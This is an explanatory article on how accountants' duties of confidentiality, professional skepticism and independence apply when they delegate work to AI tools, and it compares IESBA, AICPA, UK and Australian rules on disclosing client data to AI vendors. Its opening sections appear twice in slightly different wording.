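# Confidentiality, Skepticism and Independence When Accountants Delegate Work to AI Assistants

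## The duties accountants owe and the AI tools they use

Accountants keep, check and advise on the financial records of businesses, charities, governments and households. They see payrolls, bank statements, tax files and plans for unannounced mergers, and lenders, investors and tax authorities rely on their work. Professional codes and national laws therefore impose duties on accountants that go beyond an ordinary service contract. Three of these duties become harder to uphold when accountants delegate work to artificial intelligence (AI): confidentiality, professional skepticism and independence.

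Confidentiality means respecting the private nature of what an accountant learns through work. The IESBA Code, the international ethics code for accountants, treats any information, data or other material that is not publicly available as confidential, whatever its form. A spreadsheet, a recorded call and a remark over lunch can all qualify. Professional skepticism is the auditor's duty to keep a questioning mind and assess evidence critically, including evidence that a client's managers supply in good faith. Independence is freedom, in fact and in appearance, from ties that could compromise an auditor's judgment. An auditor who owns shares in a client may judge its accounts fairly and still not be independent in appearance, because outsiders cannot tell whether the judgment was fair.

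### Which work carries which duty

In an audit, accountants from outside a company gather evidence about its financial statements and give an opinion on whether readers can rely on them. Audit is one type of assurance, which also includes less extensive reviews of accounts and opinions on other matters, such as a company's internal controls. Tax, bookkeeping and advisory work mostly serve the client rather than outsiders, so the accountant's duties differ.

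| Work | What the accountant delivers | Confidentiality | Professional skepticism | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and other assurance | An opinion for outside readers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tax | Returns, planning, representation before the tax authority | Yes | No, but an inquiring mind | Only if the firm also audits the client |
| Bookkeeping | Ledgers, reconciliations, compiled accounts | Yes | No, but an inquiring mind | Only if the firm also audits the client |
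| Advisory | Valuations, systems, advice on deals | Yes | No, but an inquiring mind | Only if the firm also audits the client |

The structure of the IESBA Code explains most of this table. A staff paper from IESBA (2026) describes the Code as a set of building blocks. Every accountant must follow the principles in Part 1. Part 2 also applies to accountants in business, such as a chief financial officer at a manufacturer, and Part 3 to those in public practice, such as an accountant who compiles a client's accounts. Only auditors and other assurance providers must also follow the independence standards in Parts 4A and 4B.

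The last column needs care because independence depends on the relationship between a firm and its client. A firm can keep one company's books and audit another, but if it does both for the same company, it ends up checking its own work.

### Who writes the rules, and which rules bind

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes the Code but does not enforce it. According to IESBA, more than 130 jurisdictions adopt, use or refer to it, including 18 of the G20 economies. The Code becomes binding when a legislature, regulator or professional body adopts it, and enforcement varies by country. Many global firms also apply it voluntarily.

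Professional bodies incorporate the IESBA Code in different ways. ACCA, which has members in many countries, adopts the Code and every revision "in their entirety and unaltered", according to its *Code of Ethics and Conduct*. ICAS, the Scottish institute, has its own code, based in substance on IESBA's. However, the IESBA provisions on selling other services to audit clients do not apply in the UK, as Buttery (2026) explains in *IESBA issues snapshot on the ethical implications of using technology, including AI*. Auditors there follow the Ethical Standard of the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK regulator of auditors. The FRC considers its requirements no less demanding than IESBA's.

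The United States divides the regulation of accountants among more bodies. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) writes a code of conduct for its members, and many state licensing rules incorporate it. Auditors of US-listed companies answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit body that Congress created in 2002 after a run of accounting scandals. It sets audit standards, inspects firms and brings enforcement cases. According to Gunderson Dettmer's *A New Day at the PCAOB*, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, appoints all five board members and approves the PCAOB's rules and budget. By law the PCAOB must publish a report on each inspection of a public-company auditor, and it issues more than 150 a year, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026). People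 who represent taxpayers before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must also follow Circular 230, a set of Treasury rules enforced by the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility. Separate federal law protects tax return information, meaning anything a person provides for preparing a return.

These binding texts mostly address technology in general terms, and most of the detailed advice on AI is in non-binding guidance. The FRC published such guidance in March 2026 on generative AI, which produces text or other content in response to prompts, and agentic AI, which pursues a goal over several steps. It was the first from any audit regulator, according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). IESBA's staff followed in July with a paper on emerging technologies, and IESBA (2026) announced that the next one would deal specifically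 with AI. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes the technical standards for audits in many countries, also chose non-authoritative material for AI and quality management because it can issue that faster than standards (IAASB, 2026).

IESBA has amended the Code itself for technology once, in revisions that date from 2023, took effect in December 2024 and reached the ICAS code on 1 January 2025. Among other things, accountants must now assess whether a technology's output suits the purpose and how far to rely on it. They must also watch for automation bias, the tendency to favor a system's output even when other information casts doubt on it. IESBA has since decided against further amendments for now because it thinks a rule for each new tool would leave the Code fragmented and soon out of date. Buttery endorses this reasoning.

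### Identify, evaluate, address

Because general rules cannot anticipate every tool, the IESBA Code and the AICPA Code both contain a procedure for situations that no specific rule covers. They call it the conceptual framework. It starts from a threat, meaning a circumstance that could lead an accountant to breach a duty. The IESBA Code sorts threats into five types:

- self-interest, where the accountant stands to gain or lose;
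- self-review, where a firm relies on or evaluates its own earlier work;
- advocacy, where it promotes a client's position;
- familiarity, where a long or close relationship dulls skepticism;
- intimidation, where pressure deters an accountant from acting objectively.

If a company asks its audit firm's tax department to calculate its tax bill, the firm's auditors would later have to check a number their own colleagues produced. This is a self-review threat, and the first step in dealing with it is to identify it.

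Next the firm evaluates how serious the threat is. A routine calculation poses less of a threat than an aggressive tax position that depends on many judgments. The firm must also apply the "reasonable and informed third party" test by considering whether an impartial outsider would probably reach the same conclusion after weighing the facts the accountant knew or should have known at the time. This hypothetical outsider need not be an accountant but must know enough to judge.

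If the threat is too high, the firm must address it. It can remove the cause by turning down the tax work, or apply a safeguard, such as a review by someone who took no part in the calculation, if that reduces the threat to an acceptable level. If neither option works, it must decline or end the engagement. Stricter independence rules for public interest entities, such as listed companies, leave less room for safeguards.

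The same steps apply when an accountant uses AI, but the effort required can vary greatly. IESBA's staff contrast an accountant at a small local company, who prepares a simple tax return using widely available software, with one at a multinational, who uses an AI tool for complex modeling behind a major investment. The first may finish the steps in minutes, while the second has to understand the model's data, assumptions and limits well enough to defend relying on it.

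In *Ethics is not the constraint on AI assurance. It is the foundation*, Peres Jorge (2026), an IESBA director, asks what "sufficient understanding" can mean when AI exceeds the comprehension of most market participants, but leaves the question open. The framework has a second weakness, which predates AI. The person who weighs a threat is often the person who wants to go ahead, and the third-party test meant to correct for this relies on a hypothetical third party. IESBA has a fair point that general principles outlast individual products, but each firm must then work out how to apply them, and some firms want more help. In comments to the PCAOB in 2026, auditors pressed for regular guidance on AI to keep practice consistent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*.

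### Five kinds of tool

For these duties, the brand of an AI model usually matters less than who runs it and on what terms.

A **consumer chatbot** is one that a person signs up for individually, under the standard terms of a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The accounting firm has signed no agreement with the vendor and may not know the account exists. Journal of Accountancy's *Accounting ethics in the age of AI* warns that client data could resurface elsewhere, because some public tools use what people type to train later models.

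**A business account** may give staff much the same model, but the firm buys it under a contract that can restrict what the vendor does with the firm's data and let the firm control who has access. Microsoft Copilot is a common example. The firm's level of protection depends on the contract's wording and the account's settings.

**AI inside accounting software** comes with a product that accountants already use or buy for a specialist purpose, such as tax research or bookkeeping. The product may already hold client records, so a new AI feature can start processing them without anyone pasting them in. The software company may in turn rely on another company's model.

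**A model run by the firm** operates on systems the firm controls. In the strictest form, the firm downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, so no client data leaves the firm. Large firms more often build their own platform on a rented cloud, which still involves an outside provider.

**An AI agent with access to client systems** can take actions as well as produce text. Depending on its permissions, it might read a client's bank feed, match payments to invoices, post entries to the ledger and email a supplier about a missing document. The model behind an agent can come from any of the four arrangements above, so this category overlaps with them. It is listed separately because an agent's mistake can change the client's records before a person has reviewed it.

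Who runs the tool matters most for confidentiality, because it determines which outsiders can receive client data. It matters for independence when the supplier is also an audit client, or when the audit firm sells the tool to one. Auditors have to question the output whoever runs the tool, since a firm-run model can produce a confidently worded error just as a consumer chatbot can. CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025) reported that George Botic, then acting chair of the PCAOB, acknowledged in late 2025 that AI can let auditors analyze whole populations of transactions, but warned that relying on it too heavily could threaten their skepticism and judgment.

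### How many accountants use AI, and for what

Estimates of AI adoption range from about a third to more than four-fifths, largely because surveys ask different questions. At the low end, the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) found that 34% of tax firms were using generative AI as organizations and 14% were using agentic AI. The online survey covered 1,514 professionals in law, tax, risk and government in October and November 2025. It included only people familiar with AI, so even these figures may be somewhat high.

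At the high end, Thomson Reuters' *Actionable insights for tax & audit firm leaders* (2026) reports that 81% of 538 tax and audit professionals in more than 40 countries said they regularly used AI in their daily work. They were part of a larger survey that ran in March and April 2026, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026). Some of the gap between 34% and 81% is probably real growth over a few months, but I suspect more of it arises because one survey measured adoption by firms and the other measured use by individuals. Of the same tax and audit group, 35% said they used AI tools their firm had not authorized.

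## The duties accountants owe and the AI tools they use

Accountants keep, check and advise on the financial records of businesses, charities, governments and households. They see payrolls, bank statements, tax files and plans for unannounced mergers, and lenders, investors and tax authorities rely on their work. Professional codes and national laws therefore impose duties on accountants that go beyond an ordinary service contract. Three of these duties become harder to meet when accountants hand part of their work to artificial intelligence (AI): confidentiality, professional skepticism and independence.

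Confidentiality means respecting the private nature of whatever an accountant learns through work. Under the IESBA Code, the international ethics code for accountants, any information that is not publicly available is confidential, whether it comes from a spreadsheet, a recorded call or a remark over lunch. Professional skepticism is the auditor's duty to keep a questioning mind and assess evidence critically, including evidence that a client's managers supply in good faith. Independence is freedom, in fact and in appearance, from ties that could compromise an auditor's judgment. An auditor who owns shares in a client is not independent, even if they judge its accounts fairly, because outsiders cannot tell whether the shares influenced that judgment.

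### Which work carries which duty

In an audit, accountants from outside a company examine its financial statements, gather evidence and give an opinion on whether readers can rely on the statements. Audits are one kind of assurance work, which also includes less extensive reviews of accounts and opinions on other matters, such as a company's internal controls. Tax, bookkeeping and advisory work mostly serve the client rather than outsiders, so the accountant's duties are different.

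| Work | What the accountant delivers | Confidentiality | Professional skepticism | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and other assurance | An opinion for outside readers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tax | Returns, planning, representation before the tax authority | Yes | No, but an inquiring mind | Only if the firm also audits the client |
| Bookkeeping | Ledgers, reconciliations, compiled accounts | Yes | No, but an inquiring mind | Only if the firm also audits the client |
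| Advisory | Valuations, systems, advice on deals | Yes | No, but an inquiring mind | Only if the firm also audits the client |

Most of this table follows from the structure of the IESBA Code, which a staff paper from IESBA (2026) describes as a set of building blocks. Part 1 holds the principles that every accountant must follow. Accountants in business, such as a manufacturer's chief financial officer, must also follow Part 2. Part 3 is for accountants in public practice, and one who compiles a client's accounts follows only Parts 1 and 3. Auditors and other assurance providers must also follow the independence standards in Parts 4A and 4B. Part 5, on sustainability reports, stands alone.

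The last column needs careful reading because independence depends on the relationship between a firm and its client. A firm can keep one company's books and audit another's, but if it does both for the same company, it checks its own work.

### Who writes the rules, and which rules bind

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes the Code but does not enforce it. According to IESBA, more than 130 jurisdictions, including 18 of the G20 economies, adopt, use or refer to it. The Code becomes binding when a legislature, regulator or professional body adopts it, and enforcement varies by country. Many global firms also apply it voluntarily.

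Professional bodies adopt IESBA's code in different ways. ACCA, which has members in many countries, adopts all revisions "in their entirety and unaltered", according to its *Code of Ethics and Conduct*. ICAS, the Scottish institute, has its own code, which is substantially based on IESBA's. IESBA's provisions on selling other services to audit clients do not apply in the UK, as Buttery (2026) explains in *IESBA issues snapshot on the ethical implications of using technology, including AI*. Auditors there follow the Ethical Standard of the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK regulator of auditors. The FRC considers its own requirements no less demanding.

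The United States divides the regulation of accountants among more bodies. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) writes a code of conduct for its members, and many state licensing rules incorporate it. Auditors of US-listed companies answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit body that Congress created in 2002 after a run of accounting scandals. It sets audit standards, inspects firms and brings enforcement cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, appoints all five board members and approves the PCAOB's rules and budget, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *A New Day at the PCAOB*. By law the PCAOB must publish a report on each inspection of a public-company auditor, and it issues more than 150 a year, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026). People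 who represent taxpayers before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must also follow Circular 230, a set of Treasury rules that the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility enforces. Separate federal law protects tax return information, which is anything a person provides so that a return can be prepared.

IESBA deliberately keeps its Code neutral about particular technologies, and the AICPA takes a similar approach. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Accounting ethics in the age of AI*, the AICPA applies its existing rules on competence, due care, client information and services to audit clients, and adds staff articles and nonauthoritative answers to common questions.

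Most of the detailed advice on AI is therefore in non-binding guidance. In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on generative AI, which produces text or other content in response to prompts, and agentic AI, which pursues a goal over several steps. It was the first such guidance from any audit regulator, according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). IESBA's staff followed in July with a paper on emerging technologies. It covers the features that make them risky, such as opacity and a tendency to give different answers to the same input, and states that accountants stay responsible for their judgments at any level of automation, according to Buttery's summary, *IESBA issues guidance on the ethical implications of emerging technologies* (2026). IESBA (2026) announced that a publication specifically about AI would come next.

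IESBA revised its Code in 2023 to address technology, and the revisions entered the ICAS code on 1 January 2025. Among other things, they require accountants to assess whether a technology's output suits the purpose and how far to rely on it, and to watch for automation bias, the tendency to favor a system's output even when other information casts doubt on it. IESBA has since decided against further amendments for now. It reasons, and Buttery agrees, that a rule for each new tool would leave the Code fragmented and soon out of date.

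### Identify, evaluate, address

Because general rules cannot anticipate every tool, the IESBA Code and the AICPA Code share a procedure for situations that no specific rule covers, the conceptual framework. It starts from a threat, meaning a circumstance that could lead an accountant to breach a duty. IESBA sorts threats into five types:

- self-interest, where the accountant stands to gain or lose
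- self-review, where a firm relies on or evaluates its own earlier work
- advocacy, where promoting a client's position may cost the accountant objectivity
- familiarity, where a long or close relationship dulls skepticism
- intimidation, where pressure deters an accountant from acting objectively

If a company asked its audit firm's tax department to calculate its tax bill, the auditors would later have to check a number their own colleagues produced. The first step is to identify this as a self-review threat.

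Next the firm evaluates how serious the threat is. A routine calculation poses less of a threat than a tax position that requires many judgments. The firm must also apply the "reasonable and informed third party" test by considering whether an impartial outsider, weighing the facts the accountant knew or should have known at the time, would probably reach the same conclusion. This imagined outsider need not be an accountant but must know enough to judge.

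If the threat is too high, the firm must either remove the cause by turning down the tax work or apply a safeguard, such as a review by someone who took no part in the calculation, provided this reduces the threat to an acceptable level. If it can do neither, it must decline or end the engagement. Stricter independence rules for public interest entities, such as listed companies, leave less room for safeguards.

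The same steps apply when an accountant uses AI, but the effort required can vary greatly. IESBA's staff compare an accountant at a small local company who uses widely available software to prepare a simple tax return and one at a multinational who uses an AI tool for complex modeling behind a major investment. The first may complete the steps in minutes, while the second has to understand the tool's data, assumptions and limits well enough to defend relying on it.

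In *Ethics is not the constraint on AI assurance. It is the foundation*, Peres Jorge (2026), an IESBA director, asks what "sufficient understanding" can mean when AI exceeds the comprehension of most market participants, but leaves the question open. Another weakness in the framework predates AI. The person who weighs a threat is often the person who wants to go ahead, and the third party in the test meant to correct for this is hypothetical. IESBA has a fair point that general principles outlast individual products. However, each firm must work out for itself how to apply them, and some want more help. In comments to the PCAOB in 2026, auditors pressed for regular guidance to keep practice consistent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*.

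### Five kinds of tool

For these duties, the brand of an AI model usually matters less than who runs it and on what terms.

An individual opens a consumer chatbot account with a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic under that company's standard terms. The accounting firm has no agreement with the company and may not know the account exists. Some public tools use what people type to train later models, so client data could resurface elsewhere, as the Journal of Accountancy warns.

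A business account, such as Microsoft Copilot, may give staff much the same model, but the firm buys it under a contract. The contract can restrict what the vendor does with the firm's data and let the firm control who has access. The firm's protection depends on the contract's wording and the account's settings.

Accountants also encounter AI in software they already use for bookkeeping, tax research or audit. The product may already hold client records, so a new AI feature can start working on them without anyone pasting them in. The software company may rely on another company's model.

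Some firms run a model themselves. A firm can download one and run it on its own machines, which keeps all client data on site. It can also build its own platform on a rented cloud, but that involves an outside provider.

AI agents with access to client systems are another kind of tool. Depending on its permissions, an agent might read a client's bank feed, match payments to invoices, post entries to the ledger and email a supplier about a missing document. Either a vendor or the firm may run the underlying model, so agents overlap with the other kinds of tool. They need separate treatment because a mistake can change the client's records before a person has checked the agent's work.

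Who runs an AI tool matters most for confidentiality, because it determines which outsiders can receive client data. It also affects independence when the supplier is an audit client or when the audit firm sells the tool to one. Auditors need to be skeptical whoever runs the tool, because firm-run models and consumer chatbots can both produce confident errors. CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025) reported that George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, acknowledged in late 2025 that AI can let auditors analyze whole populations of transactions, but warned that relying on it too heavily could threaten their skepticism and judgment.

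### How many accountants use AI, and for what

Estimates of AI adoption range from about a third to more than four-fifths, largely because surveys use different questions. At the low end, the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) found that 34% of respondents at tax firms said their organizations were using generative AI, and 14% said they were using agentic AI. The online survey, conducted in October and November 2025, covered 1,514 professionals in law, tax, risk and government. It included only people familiar with AI, so even these figures may be somewhat high.

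A much higher figure comes from Thomson Reuters' *Actionable insights for tax & audit firm leaders* (2026), in which 81% of 538 people working in tax and audit firms in more than 40 countries said they regularly used AI in their daily work. They were part of a larger survey that ran in March and April 2026, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026). Some of the gap between 34% and 81% may be real growth over a few months, but much of it probably arises because one survey measured adoption by organizations and the other measured use by individuals. Individuals can also adopt AI faster than their employers, and 35% of the same group said they used AI tools their firm had not authorized.

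Tax research shows the fastest measured growth in AI use. Accounting Today's *Tax research AI usage doubles, more considering alternative billing* reported a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US accountants who do such research, in which 60% had adopted AI for it, up from 33% a year earlier. General-purpose public models such as ChatGPT and Claude were the most common tools, at 90%, while 46% used AI built for tax. Blue J, which sells AI for tax research, ran the survey with CPA.com. Thomson Reuters also sells software to accountants, so the companies behind these numbers all benefit if adoption looks rapid. There is little doubt that AI use is rising, but the exact levels should be treated with some caution.

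The Thomson Reuters Institute found that 69% of tax and accounting professionals who use generative AI use it for tax research and 57% use it to summarize documents. Bookkeeping, tax advice and return preparation each stood at 53%, so delegation extends well beyond research.

EY, one of the four largest accounting networks, has added cooperating AI agents to EY Canvas, its audit platform. The deployment covers 160,000 audit engagements and runs on Microsoft's cloud, according to The Paypers' *EY launches agentic AI in audit across global and MENA markets*. Canvas processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries a year and serves 130,000 staff. EY expects the agents to support every stage of an audit by 2028.

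## When sending client data to an AI tool counts as disclosure

EY's audit agents run on Microsoft's cloud, and a sole practitioner who uses a chatbot also sends client data to another company's computers. Disclosure occurs when someone outside the firm gains access to confidential information. It usually requires the client's permission or, under some codes, a contract with the recipient. Neither the IESBA Code nor the AICPA Code explains how the term applies to an AI model.

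### The path of one ledger

Suppose a bookkeeper uploads a year's ledger for a client, a bakery with nine employees, to a chatbot and asks it to find duplicate payments. The ledger shows each employee's wages, the price the bakery pays for flour and the repayments on a loan the owner has not mentioned to the staff.

The file is encrypted as it crosses the internet, and the vendor's servers decrypt it because the model ordinarily needs readable text to work on. This gives an outside company the technical ability to read the ledger before the bookkeeper sees an answer, whether or not anyone there ever reads it. Producing the answer does not in itself train the model.

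By default, OpenAI saves ChatGPT conversations, including any ledger uploaded to them, until the user deletes them. The owner of a ChatGPT Enterprise account, a version for organizations, can set a time limit of 90 days or more. After a deletion, OpenAI takes up to 30 days to remove the conversation, or longer if the law requires it to keep the data, according to its listing in Slack's app directory. A ledger uploaded on 1 March under the shortest limit could therefore remain with OpenAI until 29 June. Storage is shorter for firms that connect their own software directly to OpenAI's models. The period is 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and the prevention of harm, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas.

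According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company also removes deleted chats from its storage within 30 days for consumer versions of Claude. If the user lets the company train on the chats, however, it can keep them for five years, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*. A ledger uploaded on those terms in December 2026 could still be in storage in December 2031.

People may also see the ledger. According to a guide by Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, OpenAI may run business customers' data through automated classifiers, and authorized employees can read it under certain conditions. Probably no one looks at most ledgers, but the bookkeeper can't confirm that no one has looked at the bakery's.

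The vendor may then pass the ledger to companies it hires. Business customers who accepted the February 2024 version of OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) consented in advance to OpenAI's use of subcontractors. OpenAI promised customers who had subscribed to email alerts 15 days' notice of any change in subcontractors, and they could object on reasonable grounds. A firm that never subscribed might not learn that another company had begun to handle its clients' data.

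The last step is deletion, which only the vendor can complete. The bookkeeper can delete the chat but has to take the vendor's word that the other copies are gone, and a court order or a break-in can come before they are deleted.

### What the IESBA Code requires

In the many countries that use the IESBA Code, paragraphs R114.1 to R114.3 govern the confidentiality of the bakery's ledger. In its *Final Pronouncement* (2023), South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, adopted them for the auditors it registers.

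Under the general duty in R114.1, accountants must respect the confidentiality of what they learn through professional and business relationships and stay alert to accidental disclosure. They must also take reasonable steps to ensure that their staff, and individuals who give them advice or assistance, respect the same duty. According to the explanatory text, they have to protect information during its collection, use, transfer, storage or retention, dissemination and lawful destruction. Once the bookkeeper uploads the ledger, the vendor stores and destroys the data. The bookkeeper still owes the duty at those stages and can only meet it by finding out beforehand how the vendor handles them.

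R114.2 prohibits accountants from disclosing confidential information or using it for their own advantage, their firm's or a third party's. Both prohibitions continue after the client leaves, even if the information has become public, properly or not. If a hacker posted the bakery's wages online, the bookkeeper could not treat that as permission to paste them into a chatbot.

R114.3 allows two exceptions. Accountants may disclose information when they have a legal or professional duty or right to do so, such as when a court demands documents. They may also disclose it with authorization from the client, or from someone else entitled to give it, as long as no law forbids the disclosure.

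A confidentiality contract with the recipient is not among the exceptions. A firm might argue that a vendor bound by such a contract is assisting the accountant and so falls under R114.1. This argument is plausible but weak, because R114.1 refers to individuals and a duty to supervise helpers does not cancel the prohibition in R114.2. A firm that follows the IESBA Code is safer if it has the client's authorization as well as the contract.

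IRBA's text, which follows IESBA's here, allows general authorization in some circumstances, such as for internal training. When a firm asks for permission for a specific purpose, it might tell the client what information it will use and why, who will do the work, and whether the output could identify anyone. The text also recommends considering whether the recipient is appropriate, whether the disclosure could harm third parties, and which laws apply where the information originates and where it is disclosed. The bakery's nine employees are third parties. The owner can authorize the upload on behalf of the business, but that may not satisfy the privacy laws that protect the employees.

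The engagement letter, the contract that sets out an accountant's work, is the obvious place to get a client's authorization, but R114.1 also protects prospective clients, who have not signed one yet. A firm that wants to load a prospect's accounts into an AI tool to estimate a fee would therefore need to ask for permission separately.

### The American rule: a contract or consent

Rule 1.700.001 of AICPA's *Code of Professional Conduct* (2026) at first appears stricter. An accountant in public practice may not disclose confidential client information without the client's specific consent, apart from listed exceptions such as a valid subpoena. Confidential client information means anything obtained from the client that is not publicly available. IESBA's definition is somewhat broader because it also includes nonpublic information from other sources.

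An interpretation of the rule, 1.700.040, relaxes it for third-party service providers, meaning outside businesses or people who help the accountant deliver a service. Before disclosing anything to a provider, the accountant should take one of two routes:

- sign a contract that obliges the provider to keep the information confidential, and obtain reasonable assurance that the provider has procedures to prevent unauthorized release
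- obtain the client's specific consent

The first route requires reasonable assurance as well as a contract. How much checking that takes depends on the circumstances, including how much the provider publishes about its controls. A small firm could probably rely on a large AI vendor's published security documents, but it would need to question a start-up with a two-page website directly. Marketing claims are weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* promises business customers that their data "always remains confidential", but a firm still needs to find the corresponding clause in its contract.

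With a consumer account, the firm almost always lacks the vendor agreement that the first route requires, so it would need the bakery's specific consent and may not know that. Under the AICPA Code, a partner may be responsible for the acts of people the partner has the authority to control, so not knowing is not a reliable defense.

Interpretations are guidelines, but an accountant who departs from one has to justify doing so in any disciplinary hearing. Where no interpretation applies, an accountant who cannot demonstrate safeguards against a significant threat has broken the rule. Firms therefore have good reason to record what they checked about a vendor and when.

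### Is an AI model just another tool?

Some accountants would object that they have stored client records in hosted software and emailed them for years without treating it as disclosure. They would argue that an AI model is also software the accountant operates, so uploading a ledger to a chatbot is no more a disclosure than saving it to cloud storage. In their view, disclosure happens only when a human outsider reads the data.

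The last point is correct, but the argument still fails. The AICPA Code counts record storage and software hosting as third-party services. It does not require accountants to tell clients about such administrative support, but its confidentiality interpretation has no matching exemption. A firm that stores ledgers with a cloud company should therefore have the same contract and assurance, even though storage is uncontroversial.

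Disclosure probably does not depend on whether anyone reads the data. An accountant who left a paper ledger with a stranger would still be to blame if the stranger never opened it. A storage company can hold an encrypted file it cannot read, but an AI vendor ordinarily has to decrypt the file to produce an answer, and may also screen it.

Regulators have treated entering client data into public AI tools as disclosure, but have left some room to argue that using other AI tools is not. In Australia, the Tax Practitioners Board's *The use of Artificial Intelligence and the Code of Professional Conduct* (2026) advises that entering client information into AI tools can amount to disclosure to a third party, depending on how the accountant configures and uses them. MY-CPE, a training company, says the most contested issue in applying the US tax-data rules to AI is whether the AI counts as a tool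 or an outside processor. Its test is whether identifiable client data enters the AI.

The argument does hold for a model that runs on the firm's own machines with no connection to the vendor. Nobody outside the firm gains access to the client data, just as when an accountant uses a spreadsheet program on a laptop. Disclosure depends on whether an outsider gains access, whether or not the software uses AI.

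Whether sending client data to an AI tool counts as disclosure matters more for an Australian tax agent than for an American firm with a business account. The American firm gains little by denying disclosure, because a good contract satisfies the interpretation anyway.

### Where the UK and Australia draw the line

UK tax advisers follow a code called Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation (PCRT), which requires them to have proper and specific authority from clients before disclosing information to third parties. A revised version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to AAT Comment's *Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation bodies publish guidance on using AI*. The professional bodies behind the code issued guidance on AI the same month. ACCA's *Topical guidance covering the application of PCRT to the ethical use* (2026) states that putting client data into a publicly available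 AI tool is likely to breach confidentiality unless the client has consented. It contrasts such tools with the ring-fenced models that some organizations run under strict controls. It is less explicit about business accounts, which fall between the two, but it suggests that members consider tools not made for public use and review what their engagement terms allow.

If its members use a public tool, ACCA advises them to make the data anonymous and generic, which takes more than deleting a name. A bakery's ledger would still show its landlord, its suppliers and perhaps an unusual product, and ACCA warns that a combination of details, such as an uncommon service, can identify a client. Some of the data may also belong to a third party under a non-disclosure agreement, as in a company acquisition, and the client's consent does not release the accountant from that agreement.

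Removing names may achieve even less in the United States. An interpretation in the AICPA Code requires specific consent before an accountant gives confidential client information to a benchmarking organization, even if the client would not be identified. The interpretation does not concern AI vendors, but it implies that nonpublic figures remain confidential without the client's name. Masking the bakery's ledger would reduce the harm from a leak, but a careful firm would still want a contract.

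The Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies (CCAB), which represents five UK and Irish institutes including ACCA, has proposed a broader restriction than the tax guidance. The June draft of CCAB's *Statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026) says accountants should "never" put client data into an AI tool without specific consent, "particularly" where the vendor may keep it for training or it might become public. Read literally, this covers even a business account with strict privacy terms or a model run in the firm's own office. But the draft also recommends enterprise-grade tools that do not train on customers' data, which suggests that consent is not meant to be the main protection in every case.

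The statement's wording may change. CCAB's *AI Hub* explains that AI tools wrote the drafts from which its ethics group assembled and refined the text, partly to provoke discussion. According to PQ Magazine's *CCAB launches AI Hub*, the responses were to be discussed at an online event on 25 September 2026. Accountants should treat the statement as a consultation draft, so the narrower tax guidance is the better guide to current expectations in the UK.

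Australia has a stricter binding rule for tax work. Item 6 of its statutory code for tax practitioners forbids them from disclosing any information about a client's affairs to a third party without the client's permission or a legal duty to disclose it. The Tax Practitioners Board published its final guidance on AI on 22 July 2026, after consulting on a draft in March. Under this guidance, a third party is anyone other than the client and the practitioner. The information need not belong to or come from the client, so the rule also covers a supplier's letter about the bakery's debts.

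An Australian tax agent needs the client's permission even with a confidentiality contract in place. The board accepts a signed engagement letter, and a general authority to disclose to third parties may be enough. It recommends telling the client who will receive the data, where it will be stored and whether AI tools may be involved. Separate privacy rules apply if the ledger contains tax file numbers, the identifiers that Australia issues to taxpayers. Accountants who belong to one of the three main Australian professional bodies must also follow APES 110, the national ethics code, which the board treats as useful guidance for everyone else.

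### The bakery's ledger through three kinds of tool

The table applies these rules to the ledger. The consumer column uses Anthropic's terms, and the business column mainly uses OpenAI's. Other vendors' terms differ, and vendors often change their terms.

| | Consumer account | Business account | Model on the firm's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who outside the firm gains access | The vendor and possibly its subcontractors | The vendor and its subcontractors, under a contract with the firm | Nobody |
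| How long copies last | Up to 30 days after deletion, or up to five years if the user allows training | Until deletion by default, plus up to 30 days. Enterprise owners can set a limit of 90 days or more | As long as the firm chooses |
| Training on the ledger | Depends on the user's setting | Not by default | Only if the firm does it |
| IESBA Code | Needs authorization | Authorization is the safer course | No disclosure, but the firm must still protect the data |
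| AICPA Code | Needs specific consent | Needs a contract and reasonable assurance, or specific consent | No outside provider, so neither is necessary |
| UK tax guidance | Likely breach without consent | Less explicit. Check the engagement terms | Acceptable with strict controls |
| Australian tax code | Needs permission | Usually needs permission | No third party, so no permission |

The training terms come from OpenAI's business terms and Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, which lets consumer users choose whether to allow training on their data and does not apply to commercial customers.

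The last column applies only to the strictest form of a firm-run model. On a rented cloud, the firm may control the software, the settings and the deletion date, but it still needs whatever its code requires for a hosting provider. The bakery's employees are also still relevant, because IESBA's duty covers confidentiality within the firm. A model that lets every colleague search every client's payroll could breach that duty even if no outsider is involved.

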